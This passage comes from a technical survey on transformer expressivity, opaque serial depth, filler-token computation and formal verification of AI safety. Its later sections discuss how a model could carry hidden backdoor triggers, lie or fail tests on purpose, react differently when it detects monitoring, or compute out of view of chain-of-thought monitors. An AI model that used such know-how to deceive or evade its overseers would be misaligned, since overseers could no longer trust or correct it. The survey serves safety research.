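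| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth from the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

They then used the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers each contain many parallel feed-forward networks and send each token through only a few. With 11 billion weights active per token, it had a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones. However, most of the gap comes from their example having fewer and simpler layers (28, against Gemma's 48), which a designer could also choose for a dense model. They also evaluated it at 512 tokens instead of 128,000, but shortening Gemma's input to 512 tokens would reduce its hand-counted depth by only about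 2%.

Later figures from the same calculator show the opposite pattern. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, report a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the larger dense model Gemma 4 31B. They explain that the mixture-of-experts code sorts the tokens by expert, so that each expert processes its tokens together, and then restores the original order. The calculator counts this sorting, although it only saves time and a circuit could leave it out.

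### How one judgment changes the result

DiffusionGemma, a version of Gemma 4 26B A4B, starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps, instead of writing its answer one token at a time. Each step passes to the next the current tokens and, for each position, an average of all token embeddings weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

| Model, at 256,000 tokens | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
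|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if nothing between steps is interpretable | 608,016 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate states are interpretable | 23,571 |

DiffusionGemma's depth is therefore either 28.6 times or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model, although the weights and the computation are the same in both cases. The higher figure assumes that the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the figure about a third as large.

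Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry information that people could not read as tokens. When they kept only the tokens with at least 3% probability at each position and replaced the rest with a uniform background, performance on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks did not fall. Even in the first steps, at least 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a token at the same or a nearby position in the final text. So the vectors seem to hold mostly guesses about the final text.

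In one example from Engels and colleagues, though, the final text leaves out a step that the model needed. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the following numbers, and then replaced it. A monitor would have to read the intermediate steps to see this. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their argument that the steps are interpretable is not conclusive, and that a differently trained model might use its vectors in less readable ways.

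### A rule that works before training

The AI safety group Redwood Research has proposed a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). Under this rule, a node counts as an interpretable bottleneck only if it meets three conditions. First, the model must have learned to produce the outputs at that node through pretraining on human-understandable material, which includes code and images as well as prose. Second, the node must be limited to tokens whose meaning comes from that training. Third, developers must not have modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.

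Under this rule DiffusionGemma has high depth, whatever its vectors turn out to contain. The two approaches also differ in other cases:

| What the model passes on | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary written tokens | interpretable | interpretable |
| written tokens that have become garbled through reinforcement learning | may no longer be interpretable | interpretable |
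| weighted mixtures of token embeddings | interpretable | opaque |
| internal vectors fed back as input | probably opaque if trained only to be useful | opaque |

Sheffield and colleagues chose the odd-looking second row so that developers can calculate the depth from a design and a training plan, before anyone knows how legible the model's reasoning will be. A low result therefore supports only the first premise of Korbak and colleagues' argument, and someone still has to check whether the written reasoning means what it appears to mean.

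Sheffield and colleagues also count gates differently. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of 4,490. One gate can now do several simple operations at once, and because the model's numbers have 16 bits, two of them fit into one 32-bit value. Most normalizations run alongside other steps and add little to the longest path. A local layer has depth 73 instead of 169, a global one has 79, and the output takes 32, so the total is

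22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and an input of S tokens, the result is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

The counting method can change the result by a factor of two, so they recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

Across open-weight models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights, so a model with 16 times as many active weights is about twice as deep. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold per year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as before. A change of design could increase depth much more. For example, a model that feeds its internal vectors back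 as input for 1,000 steps has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

Two recent models are deeper than their layer counts suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two long normalization procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure has depth 100, for a total of 12,200. But each procedure processes only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the high total as a flaw in their measure. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from a different type of attention.

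Outsiders cannot calculate the depth of closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models between the two may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Astra's chain of thought is also substantially harder to monitor than theirs. Greater depth may be one reason, but the cause is unknown.

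### What models do without written reasoning

Researchers can also directly measure what models achieve when they have to answer immediately. Many of these experiments give ordinary trained models padding tokens, also called filler tokens, between the question and the answer, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them.

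Newer models can solve more problems without written reasoning when they are given filler tokens or several copies of the problem. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Either one raised its accuracy without written reasoning from 45% to 51%. With written reasoning, the model solved about 91%.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and on products of two four-digit numbers. The table shows accuracy for six of the models, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

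| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

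The GPT results are less certain because OpenAI's interface does not let researchers write the start of the model's answer to stop it from reasoning in text.

Like other padding, filler tokens that researchers fix in advance let a model do more work in parallel but add hardly any serial depth. By the formula for Gemma 3 1B, adding 300 filler tokens to a 1,000-token prompt raises the depth by only about 3, from roughly 4,450. The extra positions can still help with arithmetic such as (77 + 56) − (12 × 9), where the model can work out both brackets at the same time.

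*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens at the filler positions. One task uses small systems of equations. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then computing 3da − 79 requires the values 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61%. The researchers translated the model's internal vectors, layer by layer, into the tokens they most resembled. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So the filler seems to spread an ordinary forward pass over more positions, although this comparison covers only one task.

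The model also uses what it stores at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues took the stored keys and values at these positions from one problem and inserted them into another with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 6% of cases.

Some of the gain may come from the filler shifting the model's attention or putting it in a different mode of answering, rather than from computing the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading the question, multiplication still improved in one setting.

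In another experiment, they told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so in 33.5% of those cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication did not get worse. This shows that a model can do a second task without writing about it, but this task is very easy, because a product is odd exactly when both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler made no significant difference on two harder conditions.

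Unwritten computation can sometimes be read. Brauer and colleagues had a language model interpret the tokens decoded from the filler positions, without showing it the question or the answer. On problems the tested model had solved, this recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. The method needs access to the internal vectors, and they tested it only on simple tasks with models that had no reason to hide anything.

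### Depth available and depth used

Depth counts levels of arithmetic, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean that a model can reason through 4,490 steps without writing them down. Adding up 1,152 numbers counts as 11 levels, though it is a single operation in the network. Normalizing the full vector only rescales numbers, but it makes up 40% of the depth of a Gemma 3 1B layer by the hand count.

Trained models may also leave much of their depth unused. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, yet Brauer and colleagues found that it answered only 24% of questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", even with filler. When it failed, both numbers were often present in its internal vectors, but their sum was not. More layers don't guarantee better results either. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, DeepSeek V3 scored 16.7% without filler, and Qwen3-235B, which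 has 94 layers, scored 16.2%.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined how much information a model's internal vectors contain about the reasoning it is about to write. The vectors generally contained little information about later steps, except on tasks with a regular pattern, such as PARITY. This suggests that the models had not computed the whole solution before they started writing, but a different method of decoding the vectors might have found more.

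Further training could teach a model to use more of its available depth, so low scores today do not establish an upper limit. An upper bound for a given design holds for every possible set of weights, so training cannot exceed it. But the bound shows that a model must write down its reasoning on a task only if the task is known to require more depth than the bound allows. Complexity theorists believe that certain planning problems have no low-depth solution as they grow, but this is unproved and does not specify how much depth a task of a particular size requires.

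The number of steps a person would take is a poor guide to how much serial computation a task needs. A person might follow a million moves of the five-object shuffle one at a time, but repeatedly combining the moves in pairs gives the same result in 20 rounds.

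## Could a complexity limit rule out deception or hidden triggers?

An upper bound on what a type of transformer can compute holds for every set of weights, including tampered ones. If deceiving people required a computation beyond that bound, no model of that type could deceive anyone in a single forward pass, and nobody would need to inspect its weights to know this.

This argument has two premises. The first is that every language the models can recognize lies in some class C, which the theorems establish for idealized transformers. The second is that a model can show the bad behavior only by solving a problem outside C. The second premise is false even for very simple hidden behavior.

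### A hidden trigger in one short formula

Suppose φ is a formula for the strings to which a model answers "yes", and t is a token that rarely occurs in ordinary text. The formula

(φ ∧ ¬earlier t) ∨ (¬φ ∧ earlier t)

describes a model that gives the same answers as the first one until t has appeared, and the opposite answers from then on. The only operator it adds is "at some earlier position". So if φ belongs to the logic that matches fixed-precision softmax transformers, the new formula does too. For every model of this type, there is another of the same type with a hidden trigger. This is one of the weakest logics that match any transformer. LTL, C-RASP, AC0 and TC0 all contain it, so membership in them does not exclude the trigger either.

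Li and Cotterell extend their result to models that generate text. They prove that a transformer can reproduce the output of any automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Such an automaton can implement a trigger with only two states, "t not seen yet" and "t seen", that permit different next tokens.

The logic excludes some triggers. It cannot define the set of strings that contain an a immediately followed by a b, so a model of this type cannot react to exactly that two-token phrase in inputs of every length. But it can react to an a with a b anywhere after it, and this trigger also goes off whenever the phrase appears. If both tokens are rare, the difference hardly matters. The logic also cannot define "ends with a" if one evaluates formulas just past the end of the string. But Henry and colleagues evaluate formulas at the current token to describe a model's output token by token,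 and there the formula "a" is enough to define this condition.

Triggers can also be more elaborate. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists triggers from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model. The triggers range from one fixed token to sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words.

### Which deceptions need a long computation?

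The logics and circuit classes for a single pass all include the operation "not", so if a model can compute the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, another model of the same type can give the wrong answer every time. Lying about a known fact therefore takes only one more operation than telling the truth. It is similarly easy to fail a test on purpose after recognizing its format, or to leave out a warning when a certain customer asks.

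Planning is a better candidate, but only plans whose length grows with the input might need more than constant depth. Even for those, it is usually a conjecture that no shortcut exists. If a deceptive plan has to work whatever the overseers do, looking a fixed number of moves ahead means checking whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on. A circuit can do this with alternating layers of OR and AND gates. With ten options at each of six moves, there are a million sequences to cover, but the circuit needs only about six layers to combine the results.

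Keeping an invented story consistent can also be hard. For example, finding false figures that pass every check an auditor might run can be a difficult search problem, even though checking that a given set of false accounts adds up is easy.

Even then, the model may not have to do this work when it answers. Training can store the result of a long search as a simple rule, such as behaving well whenever the input looks like a test. A model can also spread the work over many written tokens, so a limit on one pass helps only if someone reads and understands those tokens. Finally, we can't use a theorem about inputs of every length to determine which plans are too long for a particular model. Bounds on opaque serial depth are an attempt to determine this.

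### How much fits into TC0

TC0 contains far more than simple triggers, including multiplication, division and sorting. To sort a list, a circuit counts in parallel, for each number, how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place. In the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the sorted order is 10, 20, 30.

TC0 probably also contains pseudorandom functions. Anyone who has such a function's secret key can compute it quickly, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones, even after choosing many inputs and seeing the results. Naor and Reingold give two constructions in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*. Computing a value takes two steps, each of which multiplies a selection of numbers. Naor and Reingold point out that their functions are in TC0, because constant-depth threshold circuits can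 multiply many numbers at once.

One construction is secure if it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The other relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that, in a suitable group, no efficient algorithm given only g, gᵃ and gᵇ can distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random element.

If either assumption holds, knowing that a model's behavior is in TC0 does not guarantee that testers could learn to predict it from examples. The circuits are enormous at such low depth, so this shows a limit of the bound and does not predict how trained models will behave. For AC0, by contrast, Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan proved in 1989 that an algorithm can approximately learn any function in the class from random examples in slightly more than polynomial time. Transformers confined to AC0, such as those with unique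 hard attention, therefore cannot compute functions that such an algorithm cannot distinguish from random ones.

Naor and Reingold's two assumptions are unproven, and a large enough quantum computer would break both. As of early December 2026, nobody has published an efficient attack that works on ordinary computers, but recent news leaves some doubt about whether one exists. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies told US agencies about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government's cybersecurity agency considers one such discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns factoring or Diffie–Hellman.

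TC0 also contains pseudorandom functions whose security depends on lattice problems, which cryptographers chose partly because they seem to resist quantum computers. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC, a British agency, advises organizations to keep their existing timetable for adopting post-quantum cryptography.

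### Behavior that tests cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant behavior that no efficient test will reveal. The proof covers any classifier if testers can only query the model, but only certain training methods if they can also read its weights and training data.

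Kaneko shows that a common way of planting triggers does not have this power. The attacker's only influence on training is to add examples whose labels depend on the hidden condition. Successful training then means learning the condition from labeled examples. A defender with as many such examples can run the same training and get a model that reproduces the condition about as accurately. If a condition is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

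A limit on what training can learn, rather than on what a network can express, does rule out some hidden triggers. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the trigger condition was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was designed to be hard to learn. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, which may be hard to find, and the result does not cover attackers who write the behavior directly into the weights.

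### What a specification can say about deception

Suppose two models are asked whether last night's backup ran, and both answer "no", although it did. The first model is mistaken, because its internal vectors represent the backup as not having run, but the second is lying, because its vectors represent the backup as having run. If the two models give the same output on every input, they accept the same strings, so no formula about strings can tell which one is lying.

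Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar difficulty in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Verifying that a chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. They expect similar problems in verifying that an AI system never lies.

A logic can describe internal vectors too. The translation for fixed-precision transformers includes a formula for every value of every vector entry. Suppose researchers have a probe, a rule for inferring from these vectors whether the model represents the backup as having run. They can then write a formula for "the probe outputs yes and the model answers no" and check whether any input satisfies it. But a proof that no input does would not show that the probe correctly identifies what the model believes, which is an empirical question.

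Some useful properties compare two runs. For example, one might require that

M(monitored w) = M(unmonitored w) for every w,

meaning that the model's answer does not depend on which of these two tags comes before the input. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that specifications can include properties of several runs, called hyperproperties. For masked hard-attention transformers without position encodings, an algorithm can decide this one, because it asks whether two star-free languages are equal. A model could still pass and react to some other sign of monitoring.

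| Property | What it refers to | What it requires besides a proof |
|---|---|---|
| never outputs a given token | strings | an exact set of inputs |
| answers the same with either tag | pairs of strings | tags that capture the relevant difference |
| never contradicts a given probe | internal vectors | evidence that the probe reads beliefs |
| never states what it believes to be false | beliefs | a definition of belief |
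| never misleads anyone | effects on people | a model of the readers and their situation |

The last property is the hardest to specify. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a chatbot's developers cannot know whether someone will post a reply on social media or put it in a political speech. Even true statements and authentic photos can mislead when people present them out of context.

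Translating rules from English into logic can also introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that automatic translations are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, in which case a proof based on them gives false assurance.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves, according to the world model, either that the system meets the specification or that its probability of failing to do so is below some bound. The verifier may check individual outputs, so the approach can work even if nobody understands the network that produced them.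 Checking outputs also avoids much of the work of verifying weights.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee, sometimes by an amount one can calculate. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars, but by one estimate that Dickson cites, programming failures make up only about 20% of the risk to Mars missions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) adds that a policy can pass the verifier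 and still be catastrophic if the world model is fundamentally wrong. Verification also has a logical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation must fail to certify some sufficiently complex behavior that complies.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, argues that a world model has to be correct but not exact. For example, it may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a backup system. The paper recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It also states that the approach does not try to shape a model's goals or thoughts. The two sides therefore disagree less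 about deception in conversation than their papers' titles suggest.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research of this kind through Safeguarded AI, a program originally led by Dalrymple. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general AI models had improved so quickly that training specialized ones seemed much less valuable. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Ammann reports in the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million has moved from machine learning to verification tools. The original plan expressed hope for a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the program is starting with cybersecurity, where exact specifications are easier to write.

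Researchers from cryptography and other fields have founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which aims to define vague safety goals exactly and find out which are achievable.

### Narrow limits that are useful

An upper bound can still rule out a specific computation, which is useful if an adversary cannot substitute an easier one. For example, if all of a transformer's attention heads are local, a trigger beyond their combined reach cannot affect the next token, whatever the weights are. But over several passes, the model could carry information about the trigger forward in the tokens it writes.

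Other limits restrict what a deceptive model can achieve. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the model's solution is the only correct one. The model can then only give that solution or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. It cannot hide a message in its choice of solution or pick a subtly harmful variant.

*Containment Verification* (2026) proves limits on an agent's actions that hold regardless of what its model computes. The proofs require every external effect to go through a verified interface, and they cover only properties of the actions, their arguments and the state of the system. Such a proof could show that an agent never sends a message to an unapproved address, but not that its messages are honest.

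## Do the theorems apply to models as they are built and run?

A proof about an idealized transformer applies to a deployed model only if the model meets the proof's assumptions. Deployed models violate several of them, and how much this matters depends on the assumption and the kind of guarantee.

### A finite context window

The theorems allow inputs of any length, but a real model has a limited context window (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example). Only finitely many strings fit in that window, so a large enough lookup table could solve PARITY or the five-object shuffle for all of them. A theorem that no transformer of some type recognizes PARITY therefore does not imply that a particular model of that type ever gets a parity question wrong within its window.

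Behavioral and equivalence guarantees still hold when inputs are limited to the context window. If a model never produces a forbidden token after any string, it never does so after a string that fits in the window. Impossibility guarantees become weaker because they show only that the model fails on some string, and the shortest such string may be too long to fit.

The lookup table is not realistic, though. A trillion weights of 16 bits each contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so a given design of that size allows at most 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹³ different models. But there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, and so about 2 to the power of 10⁴⁷ ways to answer yes or no to each of them. Together, all the models of that design and size can produce only a vanishing share of these. This argument doesn't rely on a conjecture or require the input length to grow, but it doesn't identify any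 task that these models cannot do. A useful impossibility guarantee would have to specify a task and the depth, width and input length at which a model must fail.

### Bounds for a given depth and width

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a bound of this form for softmax transformers with causal masking. They say it is the first such bound for more than one layer that does not depend on a conjecture.

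The task is a chain of lookups. For example, a prompt might contain, in this order, a roster listing the guard for each building and day, a list showing which building each room is in, a room number, and a day. The model must then say who guards that room on that day. Three layers are enough, because the last position can read the room number in the first layer, find the building in the second, and find the guard in the third.

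If the guards were the same every day, two layers would be enough. The building list comes after the roster, so each line of the list could look up its building's guard in the first layer, and the last position could read the result in the second. But the day comes after the list, so causal masking hides it from these lines. Each line would have to store its building's guard for every possible day, and if there are enough days, the guards do not fit into a short vector.

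In general, L + 1 layers with short vectors can solve a chain of this kind with L tables, while L layers need a width that grows like a power of the input length. The proof treats sections of the prompt as parties that exchange messages. In each layer, a section receives a limited number of bits from earlier sections. For every transformer that is too narrow, there are two prompts with different correct answers that lead to the same messages. With chain of thought, a single layer is enough, since the model can write down each intermediate result. This proof that chain of thought helps does not assume that TC0 differs from any other class.

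The argument depends on masking. An unmasked transformer needs only about log L layers for the task, and a comparable bound for unmasked transformers would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

The theorem states when L layers must fail:

H · d · p ≤ n^(1/16^L),

where H is the number of heads, d the length of each head's vectors, p the number of bits per number and n the prompt length. In GPT-2 small, H · d is 768, so with 16-bit numbers the left side is 12,288. For a single layer of that width, the condition holds only for prompts of at least 10⁶⁵ tokens. For two layers it takes more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tokens, and for the model's actual 12 layers a number of tokens with about 10¹⁵ digits. The theorem is unconditional and explicit, but it does not limit any real model on any real prompt.

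Bounds on opaque serial depth have the opposite problem: they are small enough to matter, but no useful task is known to exceed them.

### The order of additions

On a chip, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258, and 257 rounds to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. If a chip adds 1,024 ones one at a time, the total stops at 256. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, it gets 1,024. In 32-bit floating point, a running total of ones would stop at about 16.8 million.

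Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the split may depend on how many requests the software is processing at once. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores each time it is run. If the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model writes, and every later token is then computed from different text.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When they rewrote the model's operations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model could vary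 by up to 9% depending on the batch size and the number and type of processors, again without random sampling. Such differences can affect a safety property. In Feng and Stiller's 2026 test, a model leaked a secret only when prompts ran in batches of eight.

Bergsträßer and colleagues state that their results carry over to floating-point numbers only if the order of evaluation is fixed and deterministic. If the order changes, any proof step that rearranges a sum must be checked again. A service whose software switches between several orders runs several slightly different functions, and a formula derived from the weights under one order describes only one of them.

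An operator who wants a behavioral guarantee can fix the order, as He and colleagues did, though this usually slows the model down. The operator can also prove the property for every order the software may use. It would also be enough to prove that the chosen token's score always exceeds every other token's by more than the largest possible rounding difference, but the 80 different answers show that real models do not always have such a margin.

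Upper bounds on expressivity are less sensitive to the order of addition, because a bound that holds for each order also holds for a service that switches between them, but someone has to prove it for each order. At fixed precision, adding from left to right and rounding after every step is a finite automaton whose state is the total so far. Leaving overflow aside, if one total is smaller than another, adding the same number to both and rounding cannot make it the larger one. So when the same numbers repeat, the total after each repetition moves in one direction until it stops changing, and it cannot alternate as a parity counter does. This argument does not cover addition in pairs. The order also changes how far a head can count, as the example with 1,024 ones shows, so it can determine whether the head distinguishes 300 matches from 400.

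### Rotary encodings, normalization and experts

Many current models combine rotary position encodings, layer normalization and mixtures of experts. The TC0 upper bound can cover all three if the model uses log precision and vectors of fixed length. A rotary attention score depends on two vectors and their positions, while normalization and the choice of experts depend on one vector. Each operation takes a fixed number of inputs of logarithmic length, so a circuit can look up the result, provided the operation is easy enough to compute that the circuits remain uniform.

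The exact matches are more fragile, since none of those described so far includes rotary encodings. Yang and colleagues proved that deeper transformers remain more expressive with rotary encodings, but this does not establish which logic describes them. A translation that assumes no position encodings may therefore give the wrong formula for a model with rotary encodings, even if it is exact for the transformers in the theorem.

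Normalization acts on each position separately, so the fixed-precision matches can include it. Chiang's bound for exact fractions excludes it because normalization divides by a square root, and the square root of a fraction is usually not a fraction.

The lookup theorem of Chen and colleagues allows any function of a single position between attention layers, so it covers normalization and mixtures of experts, except in implementations that limit how many tokens an expert accepts. With such a limit, a token's route can depend on other tokens, including those in other users' prompts, so it is no longer a function of one position. Expert routing also undermines arguments that assume small differences stay small, such as Hahn's argument about softmax and PARITY, because a tiny change in a score can switch a token to a different expert.

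### Sampling, tools and memory

The forward pass computes a probability for each token. Theorems about next-token prediction usually assume that the model outputs the most likely token, but deployed models often draw one at random. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention two common methods for this. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the most likely tokens up to a given total probability.

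Softmax gives every token a positive probability, at least before rounding. A model may therefore output a forbidden token even if it never ranks that token first. If this happens once in a million answers, it will happen about 1,000 times in a billion answers.

Top-k sampling allows a strict guarantee because the model can write a token t only after a string for which t is among the k highest-scoring tokens. These strings form a language, and the translations into logic still apply because comparing the scores is a position-wise step. But the proof has to cover every text that sampling could produce, not just the most likely continuation of each prompt.

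Tools remove most impossibility guarantees. A model that cannot compute PARITY in one pass can write a line of code and have an interpreter count the 1s. The upper bound still holds for each forward pass, but it does not limit the whole system. Behavioral guarantees still hold if they cover all strings, because a tool's output reaches the model as more tokens. But these guarantees cover only what the model writes, so someone still has to check what the tools do with it.

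Whether the theorems apply also depends on a model's memory. Suppose a model always writes the most likely token, sees only its latest 256,000 tokens and has no other storage. Its window has finitely many possible contents, so if it writes forever, it must eventually repeat the same sequence forever. The theorem that a transformer with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine does not apply to this model, because the proof requires access to everything the model has written. External storage restores this ability. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, can simulate a universal Turing machine if simple software lets it read and write an external memory.

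### Which limits depend on unproved conjectures

Some of the limits are theorems without conditions, while others would disappear if two complexity classes turned out to be equal.

| Limit | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| unique hard attention cannot recognize PARITY or MAJORITY | none |
| fixed-precision softmax without position encodings cannot recognize "ends in b" | none |
| k layers cannot do everything that k + 1 layers can, for transformers that match C-RASP | none |
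| log-precision transformers cannot compute the permanent in one pass | none |
| narrow transformers with L layers cannot follow the chain of lookups | none |
| no algorithm decides emptiness for every C-RASP program | none |
| log-precision transformers cannot solve the shuffle or evaluate Boolean formulas in one pass | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| polynomial padding, or about log n written tokens, does not help with the shuffle | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
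| padding and repeated layers are not enough to evaluate every circuit | NC ≠ P |
| some models that never leak a secret have no short proof of it | NP ≠ co-NP |

AI systems have been settling old problems in complexity theory since the autumn of 2026, so the last column may change. By early December, no proof that settles whether TC0 and NC1 differ had been reported. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of results by an OpenAI model as of October 7, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none is about this question. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that TC0 and NC1 differ.

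One recent result does concern ordinary Boolean circuits. According to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026), a Dutch news report, the computer scientist Or Zamir noticed on November 25 that a step in an OpenAI proof about matrix multiplication also implies that a circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs a number of gates that grows slightly faster than the input. Daniel Weis wrote out the derivation the same day and checked it by computer. The result cannot separate TC0 from NC1, because a constant-depth circuit can check for duplicates by comparing all pairs at once, which puts the problem in both classes.

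A fairly modest bound would be enough if it concerned the right problem. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed this in 2010 with an argument that works for the shuffle. Suppose constant-depth threshold circuits of size n^k can solve it. One can then cut the input into blocks of n^δ symbols, use a small circuit to replace each block by the single rearrangement it amounts to, and repeat this about 1/δ times. Each round takes about

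n^(1−δ) · (n^δ)^k = n^(1+δ(k−1))

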